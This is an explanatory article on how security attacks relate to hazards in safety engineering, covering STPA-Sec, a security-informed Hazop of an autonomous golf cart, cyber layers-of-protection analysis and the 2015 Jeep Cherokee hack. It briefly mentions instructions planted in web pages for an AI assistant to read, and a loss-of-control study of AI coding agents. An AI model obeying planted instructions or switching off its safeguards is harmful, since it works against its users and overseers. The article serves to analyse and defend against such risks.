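# Security attacks on AI systems and failures that create new hazards

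## Hazards, failures and attacks

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it behave against the interests of its owner or users. An attacker might plant instructions in a web page that an AI assistant will read, or tamper with the data a model learns from. In safety engineering, an older discipline, practitioners list the states in which a system could hurt someone, work out what could cause each state, and judge how likely that is. People disagree about how attacks fit into this list. Some hold that an attacker only makes the listed states more likely, while others hold that some attacks create new dangers, as do some ordinary failures and design changes.

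Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes safety, which aims to keep a system from harming its surroundings, from security, which aims to keep hostile agents in those surroundings from harming the system. An attack that makes a machine dangerous to bystanders belongs to both fields, which use different terms for much of what happens in it.

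An automated car crossing a junction brakes hard although the road ahead is clear, and a motorcyclist close behind cannot stop in time. The camera may have failed and reported an obstacle that is not there, or someone may have altered the camera's data to add the same obstacle. The motorcyclist could not tell which had happened. If someone altered the data, did they make a known hazard more likely or create a new one?

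This kind of braking has happened on real roads. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), the US road safety regulator's summary of its investigation into the robotaxi company Zoox, lists four crashes and describes the problem as unexpected sudden braking. Two rear-end collisions injured motorcyclists, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025). Zoox fixed two problems, one of which was that its software could brake needlessly hard when the light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near the crosswalk. A car can therefore brake this way without a broken camera or an intruder.

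### The terms

A *loss* is an outcome that the people responsible for a system want to prevent. In their handbook for the hazard analysis method STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), Leveson and Thomas (2018) say a loss can involve anything of value, such as lives, property, a mission, a reputation or sensitive information. For the car, the obvious loss is the motorcyclist's injury, but a leaked recording of the passengers would also be a loss.

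A *hazard* is a system state or set of conditions that, in bad enough surroundings, leads to a loss. In this example, the hazard is the car braking hard in a clear junction. It is a hazard even when nobody is behind the car, because the designers can control how the car brakes but not who follows it. Leveson and Thomas make the same point about a nuclear power plant, whose engineers control the release of radioactive material but not the wind.

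*Risk*, unlike *hazard*, includes likelihood. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. People often use the two words interchangeably. In July 2026 the US regulator closed an inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because of a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). In the stricter vocabulary, the braking was a hazard that turned out to pose a low risk.

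A *failure* is a system's inability to do what it is required to do, and a *fault* is the defect or disturbance that causes it. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues add a step between the two, called an error, which is a wrong piece of the system's state. A fault produces an error, and the error becomes a failure when it reaches the service that the system delivers. In the camera, a cracked solder joint (fault) corrupts an image in memory (error), and the camera reports an obstacle that is not there (failure). Many errors never become failures, since the next image may overwrite the bad one. Avižienis and colleagues also class attacks as malicious faults, so in their terms an attack can cause a failure. Here, *failure* means only a failure that no attacker caused.

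A system can become dangerous without any part of it failing. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. The software registered a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. The false signals were normal for those legs, but the software's requirements did not mention them.

In security, a *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attack can use, such as a link between the camera and the braking computer that accepts data without checking who sent it. Several definitions under *vulnerability* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, add that an event may trigger the weakness by accident. In the car, electrical noise on the same link could produce the same phantom obstacle. Most definitions in NIST's *threat* entry describe a threat as a circumstance or event that could do damage.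 For the car, that could be someone with a grudge and access to the link.

An *attack* is a deliberate act. *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines the term to include any attempt to gain unauthorised access or to compromise a system's integrity, availability or confidentiality. Under this definition, someone who sends false data to a car's braking computer has attacked the car even if the computer rejects the data.

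### Two definitions of hazard

Leveson and Thomas exclude causes from their definition of a hazard. A hazard in STPA consists of a system, an unsafe condition and the losses that condition can lead to, such as a car braking hard in a clear junction, which can lead to injury. It must not mention a component. They give "brake failure" and "operator is distracted" as examples of a common mistake, listing a hazard's cause as the hazard itself. They want the list of hazards to be short, usually no more than seven to ten entries, and general enough that it does not separate technical failures from design errors or flawed procedures.

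Neither "camera fails" nor "someone alters the camera's data" belongs on a list of hazards. Engineers consider both at a later step, as causal scenarios, which are chains of accidental or deliberate events that lead to the hazard. By this definition, the attacker in the car example has found another way to cause a hazard that the engineers had already identified.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". (The 2010 edition is still current; the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists its successor for early 2027.) A source of harm can be a substance, an object or a person, as well as a state. IEC's vocabulary entry *hazard* (2013) notes that English speakers may name a hazard after its origin or after the harm they expect from it, as in "electric shock hazard" and "drowning hazard". This wording allows the term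 "malware hazard", since a malicious program in the braking computer is a potential source of harm, as is whoever put it there. On this reading, the attacked car has a hazard that the car with the broken camera lacks.

Security vocabulary makes this reading easier still. One of NIST's definitions of *threat* is "potential cause of unacceptable asset loss", which is nearly synonymous with the IEC's definition of hazard. Khlaaf accepts the overlap and writes that, in practice, a threat can lead to a hazard or count as a type of hazard. These claims are quite different, because the attacker is at the start of a causal scenario in the first case and is listed as a hazard in the second.

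Not everyone who works with the IEC definition reads it so widely. Ladkin's *The Notion of Security Risk* quotes it and adds that engineers normally think of hazards as situations that come before harm, often states and sometimes events. The standard permits the wide reading but does not require it. The IEC definition is narrower than Leveson and Thomas's in what it counts as *harm*, which is injury and damage to health, property or the environment. An AI system that leaks passwords would therefore seem to present no hazard on that account, whereas Leveson and Thomas treat the leak as a loss like any other.

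Under the state-based definition, almost any state could count as a hazard, because almost any state leads to an accident in bad enough surroundings. Ladkin's glossary *Definitions and Terminology* gives the example of an airliner's routine flight, which would be a hazard because a strong enough storm would bring the plane down. Leveson and Thomas avoid this by adding the condition that a hazard must be a state to prevent and never one required for the system's purpose. That works well for aircraft, but it makes the list of hazards depend on what the purpose is, and Khlaaf argues that general-purpose AI models have no defined range of operating conditions against which anyone could assess them. Ladkin prefers to define a hazard as any phenomenon, of the system or its environment, that substantially raises risk without making an accident certain. Dormant malware in the braking computer would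 probably be a hazard under this definition.

Some of the disagreement about new hazards is therefore about what "hazard" means. The state-based meaning is better for testing the claim that attacks create hazards, because the claim is trivially true if every attacker counts as a hazard. The remaining question is whether an attack can put a system into a hazardous state that it could not otherwise have entered.

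### States and transitions

*From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2018) models an automated car as a set of states with transitions between them. States can be safe, hazardous or already mishaps, and transitions can carry probabilities. The paper lists an IT attack in the same table as a subsystem fault, a driver's mistake and an unforeseen obstacle, all as examples of what can endanger the car.

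A smaller version of the model is enough here. It has a set $S$ of states, a probability $p(s, s')$ of passing from state $s$ to state $s'$, a subset $H$ of $S$ that contains the hazardous states, and a starting state $s_0$. The reachable set $R$ contains $s_0$ and every state that some chain of possible transitions connects to it. For the car, five states will do:

- *Normal*: the car drives with a true picture of the road. This is $s_0$.
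- *Misled*: the car's computer registers an obstacle that is not there.
- *Stopped*: the car has pulled over and waits.
- *Hard braking*: the car brakes hard in a clear junction. This state is in $H$.
- *Brakes off*: the car moves with its brakes disabled. This state is in $H$ too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the camera fails at one junction in 100,000 and takes the car from *Normal* to *Misled*. A comparison with the radar exposes the phantom obstacle nine times in ten, and the car pulls over. The tenth time it goes to *Hard braking*. The chance of the hazard at any one junction is

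$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

The state *Brakes off* is in $H$ but outside $R$, because no transition leads to it from the road. Mechanics can disable the brakes for servicing, but an interlock allows this only while the car is on a workshop lift, and the brakes work again before the car leaves it.

The collision is deliberately left out of the five states because it depends on who is behind the car. If at one junction in fifty a motorcyclist follows too closely to stop, the chance of injury is one in 50 million, and the risk combines that chance with the severity of the injury. Gleirscher and Kugele do include mishaps as states, which the model can enter but never leave.

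Now someone alters the camera's data at every junction. The first probability, which was 1 in 100,000, becomes 1. If the radar comparison still works, the car brakes hard at one junction in ten, 100,000 times as often as before, but $H$ and $R$ still contain the same states.

Ladkin would object to giving the attack a probability, since the attack depends on the attacker's motives and skill, which engineers have no way to estimate. The objection doesn't affect $R$, because which states are reachable depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how often they happen.

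An attack that got the car into *Brakes off* or gave it a sixth state would create a new hazard, not just increase a known risk. A hazard can be called "new" because the analysts overlooked it, because the design had excluded it until an attack or a change made it reachable, or because it depends on something added to the system.

Anyone who draws such a model must also decide how much detail a state includes. Avižienis and colleagues include computation, communication, stored information, interconnection and physical condition in a system's total state. By that definition, the two cars at the junction were never in the same state, because one had a broken camera and the other had forged data in its memory. According to Ladkin's glossary, however, engineers normally use a relative state, which covers only the properties that concern them.

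Gleirscher and Kugele formally define one such coarse view, in which two states are hazard-equivalent when exactly the same hazards are active in both. Under that rule, the failed car and the attacked car count as being in the same state, *Hard braking*, and the attacker has only made a known hazard more likely. The rule also leaves out the cause of the braking, which matters for repair. Replacing the camera fixes the failed car, but the attacked car remains as dangerous as before because its link is still open to the attacker.

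## The argument that attacks add causes, not hazards

If a car with a broken camera and a car with forged camera data are in the same hazardous state, engineers have little reason to keep a separate list of hazards for attackers. Young and Leveson (2013) built a security method on a similar idea in *Systems thinking for safety and security*. They start with the states in which a system can cause a loss and ask how its design allows it to reach them, whereas security specialists usually start with threats, asking who might attack the system and by what route.

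### The premises

They do not number their premises, but the argument comes to this:

1. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss in bad enough surroundings.
2. Analysts list the hazards without regard to what might cause them.
3. An attacker acts through the system's own inputs, controls and components.
4. An attack therefore brings the system into a state that is already on the list.

The first premise is that accidents and attacks should be treated alike because they lead to the same kinds of losses. In slides from 2019, Leveson defines losses to include both inadvertent and intentional ones. The motorcyclist at the junction suffers the same injury whoever or whatever made the car brake. The second premise is Leveson and Thomas's rule that the description of a hazard must not mention its cause.

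Friendly fire illustrates the third premise. Any controller, human or automatic, acts on a model of what it controls. A missile crew may mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy because a data link dropped out or because someone fed false data into it. Either way, the crew gives the same order to fire through the same controls.

The conclusion does not follow from these three premises alone. A list that ignores causes can still be incomplete, so the argument also requires the premise that the list contains every hazardous state an attack could cause.

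### STPA-Sec, step by step

Young and Leveson named their method STPA-Sec, short for STPA for Security. It keeps the four steps of STPA but changes one word. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020) explains that users of STPA-Sec begin by listing "vulnerabilities" where a safety team would list hazards. A vulnerability in this sense is a vulnerable state of the whole system, not a weak point such as an unprotected link. From here on, "hazard" covers these vulnerabilities too.

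The analysts define the purpose of the analysis before they consider any camera or attacker. They name the losses (here, the motorcyclist's injury) and the hazards (here, the needless hard braking). They then invert the hazard to get the constraint that the car must not brake hard in a clear junction.

To model the control structure, the analysts draw the system as a set of feedback loops. The car's braking computer sends commands to the brakes, and the camera and radar send back information about the road. According to Leveson and Thomas, this step and the next are the same whether the analysis is for safety, security or privacy.

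To identify unsafe control actions, the analysts consider four ways in which each command could lead to a hazard. The controller may fail to give the command, give it when it should not, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or too short a time. For the car, one unsafe control action would be "the braking computer commands hard braking while the junction ahead is clear".

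Leveson and Thomas require such an entry to describe the real situation, not the controller's picture of it. In their example, an aircraft's automatic brakes come on during a normal takeoff. They reject a version that adds that the computer wrongly registered a landing, because that error is a cause and belongs in the last step. Deception stays out of the analysis until then, so the entry is the same whether someone has fooled the braking computer or its camera is faulty.

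In the last step, *identifying causal scenarios*, the analysts ask for the first time why the computer would give that command. The camera could be faulty, the software could overreact to a cyclist as Zoox's did, or someone could forge the camera's data. Young and Leveson change the procedure only by adding deliberate acts to this step.

A concern with security can still affect the first step, because a team that cares about secrets will name more losses than one that cares only about injuries. But the team can name a leaked recording of the passengers as a loss without assuming anything about who might leak it or whether anyone would do so on purpose.

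It is practical to leave attackers until last because a system probably has far fewer vulnerable states than threats. Analysts who start with attackers have to guess at their motives, skills and targets, and a wrong guess puts the defences in the wrong place. Designers also have much more control over the system than over attackers. Suppose the car is allowed to brake hard only when its camera and radar agree. That rule works against a vandal, a dismissed employee or an attacker nobody has thought of, as long as they cannot interfere with the radar too. It also works against electrical noise. Yu and colleagues compare the approach to reinforcing a castle's walls regardless of who the enemy is.

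This approach saves less work than it appears to, because someone still has to find the ways an attacker could get in, only now at the last step. STPA-Sec offers little help with that step. In *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks*, an Idaho National Laboratory report, Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025) found that STPA gives no explicit guidance on considering a malicious adversary and leaves this to the practitioner. They add that STPA users may assume the safety controls will work, when an attacker would try to make them fail.

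### The emergency stop of a golf cart

TIGARS, a British and Japanese research project, tried a similar approach on a real vehicle, a modified Yamaha golf cart meant to serve as a taxi on private land. The cart had automatic obstacle detection and adaptive cruise control. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2020) reports a security-informed Hazop of its design.

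In a Hazop, or hazard and operability study, a team takes each flow in a design, applies guidewords to it such as "no", "more" or "reverse", and works out what could cause each deviation and what would follow from it. The TIGARS team used standard guidewords for data and included malicious acts among the possible causes. It concentrated on three interfaces that involved machine-learning components, such as the object detector and the component that combines the results of different sensors. It assumed a sophisticated attacker with expert knowledge of the cart, because anyone can buy a vehicle once it is on sale and practise on it.

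The published extract covers the flow of images from the camera. The deviation is that no image arrives, and the team gave two causes, a hardware failure and tampering with the lens. Both lead to a hazard the team called spurious safety stopping. The cart makes an emergency stop when the cruise control fails, which is dangerous if it happens too often. The design already included a cross-check against the cart's laser rangefinder (LIDAR). The team recommended two more checks that don't depend on knowing why the picture is bad, one to detect a dead camera feed and one to assess image quality.

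Parts of the cart without machine learning were also open to attack. By sending false data to the planner, which sets the target speed, an attacker could make the cart hit obstacles that the LIDAR had detected. The attacker could also choose when to trigger the emergency brake, and Bloomfield and colleagues mention the centre of a traffic junction as a hazardous place to stop.

The cart also stopped needlessly with no attacker involved. During laboratory tests, its software sometimes judged a stationary object at a safe distance to be too close. A single misjudgement could bring the cart to a complete halt before it could accelerate again. The testers proposed that the cart should react only to several brake signals in a row. This would filter out a stray measurement, but someone able to forge one signal could presumably forge several, so the same hazard would need a different remedy when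 an attack causes it.

The Hazop is limited evidence for Young and Leveson's view. The team decided beforehand to enter malicious acts in the column for causes, so the exercise could not test whether they belonged there. The cart was also a research vehicle not built to automotive standards. The exercise does show that the classification works in practice, since it led a mixed team of safety and security specialists to specific and useful checks.

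It also shows that attackers can affect the analysis before its last step. Bloomfield and colleagues drew on PAS 11281, a British code of practice on security and vehicle safety, which warns that security concerns can change where analysts draw the system's boundary, which systems could affect safety, and whether the design's safety assumptions are valid. For example, attackers have targeted the manufacturers' servers that cars increasingly connect to. A team that had left those servers out of its analysis would have to redraw its control structure before it could list the attack as a cause, though it might still end up with the same hazards.

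### Searching for attacks from a list of hazards

If attacks only add causes, analysts can work backwards from a finished list of hazards to the attacks that could cause them, as is done in several existing methods.

Jamieson et al. (2023), in *HVA_CPS proposal*, explain their argument using a generator that feeds an electricity grid. Before the two connect, a synchroniser has to match the frequency and phase of the generator's voltage to the grid's. Otherwise large currents flow through the windings and twist the shaft. In the Aurora test of 2007, engineers repeatedly connected a 28-tonne generator out of step and destroyed it within a minute. A protection relay normally prevents such damage by disconnecting the generator when the current passes a set threshold.

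The first three steps follow STPA and identify two hazardous control actions: the synchroniser does not set the right phase and frequency before the generator connects, and the relay does not disconnect the generator in time. The analysts then model the plant's computers, accounts and network links, and a program searches the model for routes by which an attacker could cause both actions. It ranks the routes by how long a skilled attacker would probably need. In the example, the attacker enters through a web application and moves from machine to machine until they reach an engineering workstation. From there, they raise the relay's threshold and reprogram the synchroniser.

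Jamieson et al. had tried most of the steps on a complex real system, but had not yet applied the whole process to any single system. They also use "hazard" differently from Young and Leveson. They define a "hazardous vulnerability", a set of weaknesses that lets an attacker defeat control and protection together, as a type of hazard. In STPA's terms, those weaknesses belong to a causal scenario, and the hazard is a generator connected out of step with no relay to disconnect it. So a method can start from a list that names no causes and still end up defining a type of hazard by what an attacker can do.

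Chemical plants and refineries usually already have a record of accident scenarios from a process hazards analysis (PHA). The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2016) describes a way to reuse this record, called Security PHA Review. For each scenario, analysts ask whether a hacker could trigger its cause and then whether the hacker could also disable every safeguard. They count control loops, computerised safety functions and operators' responses to alarms as hackable, but not mechanical devices such as relief valves. If at least one safeguard can't be hacked, the analysts go on to the next scenario. Otherwise, they set a required level of security according to how bad the outcome would be.

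They can also recommend a safeguard that no hacker can reach. In *Security PHA review for analyzing process plant vulnerability to cyberattack*, Marszal gives the example of a pump that could build up too much pressure in its pipes. The plant could install pipes that withstand more pressure than the pump can produce, or add a relief path back to the inlet. It could also fit an overload relay to the motor, or copy the computerised safety function in analogue electronics.

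Some of the best support for Young and Leveson comes from Wright and colleagues, because they were looking for what hazard analysis misses. They compared six methods, including Hazop and STPA, with twelve principles for engineering against cyberattacks. They see most of the room for improvement in developing scenarios and judging safeguards, rather than in the earlier step of identifying how a process can deviate from its intended course. They consider the traditional methods adequate in theory for understanding deviations and consequences, if analysts develop every scenario fully and dismiss none merely as improbable. When considering an attack, analysts should give little or no credit to a safeguard that the attacker could reach.

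That proviso is serious because analysts often discard scenarios that need several independent events. Such events would hardly ever coincide by chance, but an attacker can arrange them. A plant's records might therefore contain no scenario in which the synchroniser and the relay fail at once, and Security PHA Review would have nothing to examine, even if the attack were easy. The method of Jamieson et al. handles this better because it starts from control actions and uses the program to look for combinations. But neither method can find an attack that leads to a hazard nobody listed.

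### How well the premises hold

Young and Leveson concede that nobody can prove a list of hazards complete, because no mathematical model covers a whole system and the way people will operate it. Instead, they offer a short, abstract list from which analysts derive all later, longer lists, so a reviewer can trace each entry to its origin and notice what is missing. Leveson and Thomas add that analysts should expect to revise the list. Someone who finds an unsafe control action that leads to none of the listed hazards has probably found a missing hazard.

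Thinking about attackers can therefore lengthen the list of hazards. Suppose the car's analysts had listed only needless braking. One of them then thinks of an attacker who removes a real obstacle from the camera's data, and the team realises it has forgotten the opposite hazard, a car that fails to brake. Defenders of the argument can reply that the attack revealed this hazard but did not create it, because a dirty lens could hide the same obstacle. This reply holds wherever an accident could have led to the same state, since the analysts then missed a hazard that already existed.

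A second difficulty is keeping data secret. Yu and colleagues report that other researchers have argued that STPA-Sec leaves out data exchanges not directly connected to controlling the process, and cannot cover properties such as confidentiality. In the car, a recording of the passengers sent to the manufacturer plays no part in steering or braking, so a diagram of the control loops could easily omit it.

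Analysts can solve this by naming the leak as a loss at the outset, as Leveson and Thomas allow. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) did so in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, when they applied STPA to AI coding agents working inside an AI developer. Loss of intellectual property or proprietary information is first on their list of six losses. A team that keeps to the IEC's narrower definition of harm would have no reason to include it. The gap in that team's analysis would come from its choice of losses, not from the attacker or the method.

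Yu and colleagues tested their remedy on a system that locks and unlocks a car from a smartphone. They listed three vulnerable states: the car fails to lock and nobody notices, the car fails to lock or unlock and the user does notice, and the system leaks sensitive information. They analysed the system twice, once with STPA-Sec and once with their version, which follows the flow of data instead of the control loops. The data-flow version found every causal scenario that STPA-Sec had found, and more. In one of the additional scenarios, an attacker ties up computing resources so that a function runs too late.

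The two analyses differed only in the causes they identified, as Young and Leveson would predict. But the same people did both analyses using one list of hazards, so the hazards could not have differed. Their version of the method also prompts analysts to consider confidentiality, integrity and availability in turn when they list hazards. The study does not show whether a team without those prompts would have thought of the leak.

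The most damaging objection is that the conclusion may be true by definition. If a list of hazards contains the entry "the car behaves dangerously", no attack on the car can add a hazard, and an engineer learns nothing from the claim that attacks only add causes. Leveson and Thomas partly guard against this by requiring the description of a hazard to state the actual condition, without words such as "unsafe", "unintended" or "accidental". But they also want the list to be short, and a short list for a complicated system has to be fairly general.

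The coding-agent study shows how general an entry can be. One of its eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the deployed model. An over-optimistic test result could cause this mismatch, as could an employee who switches off a safeguard to save time or an intruder who does so to cause harm. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately chose a high level of abstraction to keep their models manageable. They also warn that other analysts would plausibly derive different hazards from the same sources, which means that whether an attack adds an entry can depend on who wrote the list. They say that such methods make the analysts' judgements open to inspection but do not eliminate them.

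One way to keep the claim meaningful is to ask whether each hazard yields a constraint that engineers can test. They can check on a test track that a car does not brake hard in a clear junction, but to check that it does not behave dangerously, they first need a definition of dangerous behavior. The argument has content only when the listed hazards are specific enough to test. It could then be false, because an attack might produce a specific condition that no entry describes. Critics cite industrial cases in which they believe this happened.

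The third premise, that attackers work through the system's own components, is harder to defend when the attacker supplies the component. Wright and colleagues warn that compromised parts or software from a supplier can introduce latent hazards, and none of the six methods they reviewed addressed the supply chain. Counting a malicious part as the system's own once someone installs it would make the premise fit these attacks, but the premise would then exclude nothing, because "the system's own components" would include whatever an attacker puts there.

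Even when the list of hazards is complete, an attack can make one of them newly reachable. Analysts ideally list the hazards before anyone designs the safeguards, and Leveson and Thomas do not let them drop an unsafe control action because a safeguard exists. A careful list for the car would therefore include moving with the brakes disabled, although the workshop interlock prevents this on the road. An attacker who defeats the interlock adds nothing to the list, so Young and Leveson's conclusion stands. But their argument is about $H$, the set of hazardous states in the five-state model, and the attacker has enlarged $R$, the set of states the car can reach. An engineer who had marked that hazard as dealt with would have to reopen it.

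## How an attack changes likelihood

An attack can make the estimated likelihoods of existing hazards wrong without creating a new hazard. Safety engineers base these estimates on how often parts break and people make mistakes, and they usually multiply the probabilities, assuming that failures are independent. These methods do not suit attacks, because an attacker can choose the route to a hazard, defeat several safeguards at once, try again after failing, and wait for the worst moment.

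### Choosing the route

A failure that may happen by accident once in a million times might happen every time if an attacker can trigger it, as Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. Suppose a car's software mistakes a certain pattern of shadow for an obstacle, and the pattern appears in one camera image in a million. Someone who knows the pattern can paint it on the road, and the software will then make the mistake a million times as often at that spot, even though nobody has touched the car.

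Suppose there are ten such patterns, all equally rare. If engineers correct the software for nine of them, accidental misreadings fall by 90%, but the attacker can paint the tenth and succeed as easily as before.

Qi and colleagues describe this as a difference between two mathematical problems. Safety work usually tries to make the average loss small, while security work tries to make the worst loss small. In symbols, the two aims are

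$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[L(\theta, x)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{\theta}\ \max_{x \in A}\ L(\theta, x),$$

where $\theta$ is the design, $x$ is a situation, $L$ is the loss, $D$ is the mix of situations that ordinary use brings, and $A$ is the set of situations an attacker can bring about. Correcting nine patterns out of ten greatly reduces the average and leaves the maximum where it was. That is why security researchers often write off a defence once a single attack gets past it. The nine corrections are still worth making, because most drivers will never meet an attacker, and Qi and colleagues warn that people preoccupied with attacks may neglect cheap measures that prevent accidents.

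### Defeating safeguards together

Imagine a plant with two barriers against the same accident. Each fails once in 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion when the barriers have to work, and there are ten demands a year. If the barriers fail independently, the plant can expect

$$10 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = 0.00001$$

accidents a year, or one in 100,000 years. Then suppose that an attacker has a 5% chance each year of disabling both barriers and causing a demand. The yearly figure rises to 0.05001, about 5,000 times as high, and the plant can expect an accident every 20 years. Buying better barriers would hardly help. If each became ten times as reliable, the figure would fall only from 0.05001 to 0.0500001.

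Keeping the barriers separate helps far more. If an attacker can disable only one of them for the year and has to wait for ordinary demands, the expected number of accidents that year is 0.01. Multiplying by the 5% chance of the attack gives 0.0005, about 50 times the original figure instead of 5,000 times.

Analysts at process plants already do this kind of calculation. They use layers of protection analysis (LOPA) after a Hazop to decide whether a hazard needs another safeguard. For each event that could start an accident, they multiply its yearly frequency by the chance that every safeguard fails. They then add up the results and compare the total with a target. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) extends LOPA to attacks in a method called CLOPA.

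A plant's control system runs the process, and its safety system shuts the process down if control fails. Engineers give the two systems separate sensors, computers, valves and power supplies, so it is reasonable to treat their breakdowns as independent. But the systems commonly exchange data, and an intruder who has taken over one can use that link to reach the other.

CLOPA therefore changes the sum in two places. It adds a successful attack to the events that can start an accident, with a yearly frequency of its own. It also replaces the product of the two systems' failure chances with a joint probability. Let $c$ be the chance that an attacker takes over the control system directly and $s$ the chance for the safety system. Let $u$ be the chance of crossing from control to safety, and $v$ the chance of crossing the other way. The chance that the attacker gets both is then

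$$c(s + u) + sv - cs(u + v).$$

The first two terms cover the ways an attacker can compromise both systems (attacking each directly, or attacking one and crossing to the other), and the last term removes double counting. If the systems are not linked, $u$ and $v$ are zero, leaving only $cs$, the product for independent events.

Tantawy and colleagues worked through an example on a testbed at Qatar University, which joins a simulated chemical reactor to a real industrial control system. An overflow of such a reactor could kill two or more people, and they set a target of no more than one overflow in a million years. They used the values $c = 0.033$, $s = 0.003$, $u = 0.0426$ and $v = 0.2813$, which give an attacker about a 1 in 10,000 chance of compromising both systems without the link and about 1 in 430 with it.

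Conventional LOPA requires the safety system to make overflows 113 times rarer. Including attacks in the formula raises that requirement to 500 times. If the chance of a successful direct attack on the safety system exceeded about one in 149, the plant would miss its target even if the hardware never broke down.

CLOPA's main weakness is its inputs. Tantawy and colleagues took their probabilities from a public database of vulnerabilities and from their own penetration tests, in which they tried to break into the equipment. They acknowledge that researchers have no agreed data of this kind and that nobody can accurately estimate how often outsiders will attack. Small errors also matter. Adding 0.001 to the chance of a direct attack on the safety system raises the required reliability by about 15% when the chances of attack are low, and by about 80% when they are closer to the limit. The figure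 of 500 is therefore too uncertain to use for ordering equipment, but the formula is still useful for comparing designs. For instance, the requirement is more sensitive to direct attacks on the safety system than to attacks that arrive through the control system.

### Trying again

If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

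$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a probability $p = 0.0001$ of success, a single attempt almost always fails. The chance of at least one success is 63% after 10,000 attempts and 95% after 30,000. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than this. A system that locks people out after ten attempts limits their chance of success to 0.1%, as long as they cannot get round the lock. Tantawy and colleagues considered several routes into the control system, including guessing the password of a controller that allowed unlimited attempts.

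The formula also applies to accidents, since a fleet of cars that passes 10,000 risky junctions repeats the trial 10,000 times. Engineers can estimate that number from how much people drive, but an attacker decides how many attempts to make and may pay almost nothing for each.

An attacker can also repeat an attack that has already succeeded. *The Notion of Security Risk* gives the example of a device that cuts off a large building's electricity when current leaks to earth. Experience suggests that the device will malfunction once a year, and the safety analysis allows for that. An intruder then reprograms it through the building's smart meter. Staff notice and replace it, but the intruder reprograms the new one the next day. If this continues daily, the device malfunctions 365 times as often as the analysis allowed, and replacing it does not lower the rate.

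### Picking the moment

In the car example, needless braking injures someone only about one time in fifty, because a motorcyclist is rarely close enough behind. An attacker who waits until a motorcyclist is close behind before triggering the braking can injure someone nearly every time. The car need not brake more often than before, because the attacker chooses when it brakes. The TIGARS team had the same concern about an emergency stop in the middle of a junction.

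An attacker can also strike many systems at once, which a yearly average doesn't show. Suppose each of 1.4 million cars has a one-in-a-million chance of braking needlessly on any given day. That makes 511 incidents a year, scattered across the country, which ambulance services can handle. An attack that hit the whole fleet once in 2,740 years would give the same yearly average, but ambulance services could not cope with 1.4 million incidents on a single day.

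### The Jeep Cherokee

A fleet of about that size turned out to be open to attack in 2015, when the security researchers Miller and Valasek took control of parts of an unaltered Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network. The car's maker, FCA US (2015), explained that a communications port had unintentionally been left open in the car's radio, which accepted commands without checking who sent them. The researchers got from the radio to the network that connects the car's other computers.

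In a 2015 paper for the security company IOActive, the researchers reported that any device on the same carrier's network could reach the cars from anywhere in the country. They found 2,695 vehicles in one scan, only 21 of them twice. A small population would have produced many more repeats, so they estimated that between 292,000 and 471,000 vehicles were vulnerable. The estimate was too low, as the recall covered about 1.4 million. They also judged that someone could write a program that spread from car to car without any action by the drivers. They did not write one or take over any of the cars they found in the scan.

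The researchers could not always choose when to attack. Some of the most dangerous commands were maintenance commands, which the car's computers generally ignored unless the car was moving slowly. Still, the attack had most of the features that distinguish attacks from accidents, since the researchers could choose a target, repeat a failed attempt and, in principle, reach the entire fleet through one shared flaw.

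FCA US had known of the open port since January 2014, when an outside company found it in a penetration test. By July 2015, FCA US still had no complaints, field reports or accidents it could link to the flaw. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), the form that opened the regulator's inquiry, lists no complaints, crashes or injuries and one "other" item, the researchers' demonstration. NHTSA had nevertheless asked for a safety recall. FCA US agreed, but maintained that the vulnerability was not legally a defect.

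The carrier closed the port nationwide on 23 July 2015, which removed the known long-range risk without any action by the owners. Repairing the cars took much longer. By July 2017, according to FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 vehicles had the remedy.

### Why past frequencies mislead

Such a clean record would be strong evidence that an ordinary part was safe. A statistical rule of thumb is that if nothing has gone wrong in $n$ trials, the true rate is probably below $3/n$. If the recalled cars had been on the road for two million car-years, engineers could be about 95% confident that a worn part would cause fewer than 1.5 accidents per million car-years. But the rule only works if the future resembles the past, and for the open port it did not, because hardly anyone knew the port was there for most of that time.

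Ladkin's *The Notion of Security Risk* presents a scale based on what people know rather than what has happened. At level 1, nobody knows of the vulnerability. At level 2, someone knows of it but has no working way to exploit it. At level 3, a method of exploiting it exists. At level 4, there is also a way to get that method into the particular system, and at level 5 the method is in place and needs only to run. Ladkin combines the level with the severity of the hazard and does not use probability.

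On this scale, the Jeep probably went from level 1 to level 2 with the penetration test of January 2014. By July 2015 the fleet was at level 4, because the researchers had a working method and the open port let them deliver it. There were no recorded attacks outside research during this period.

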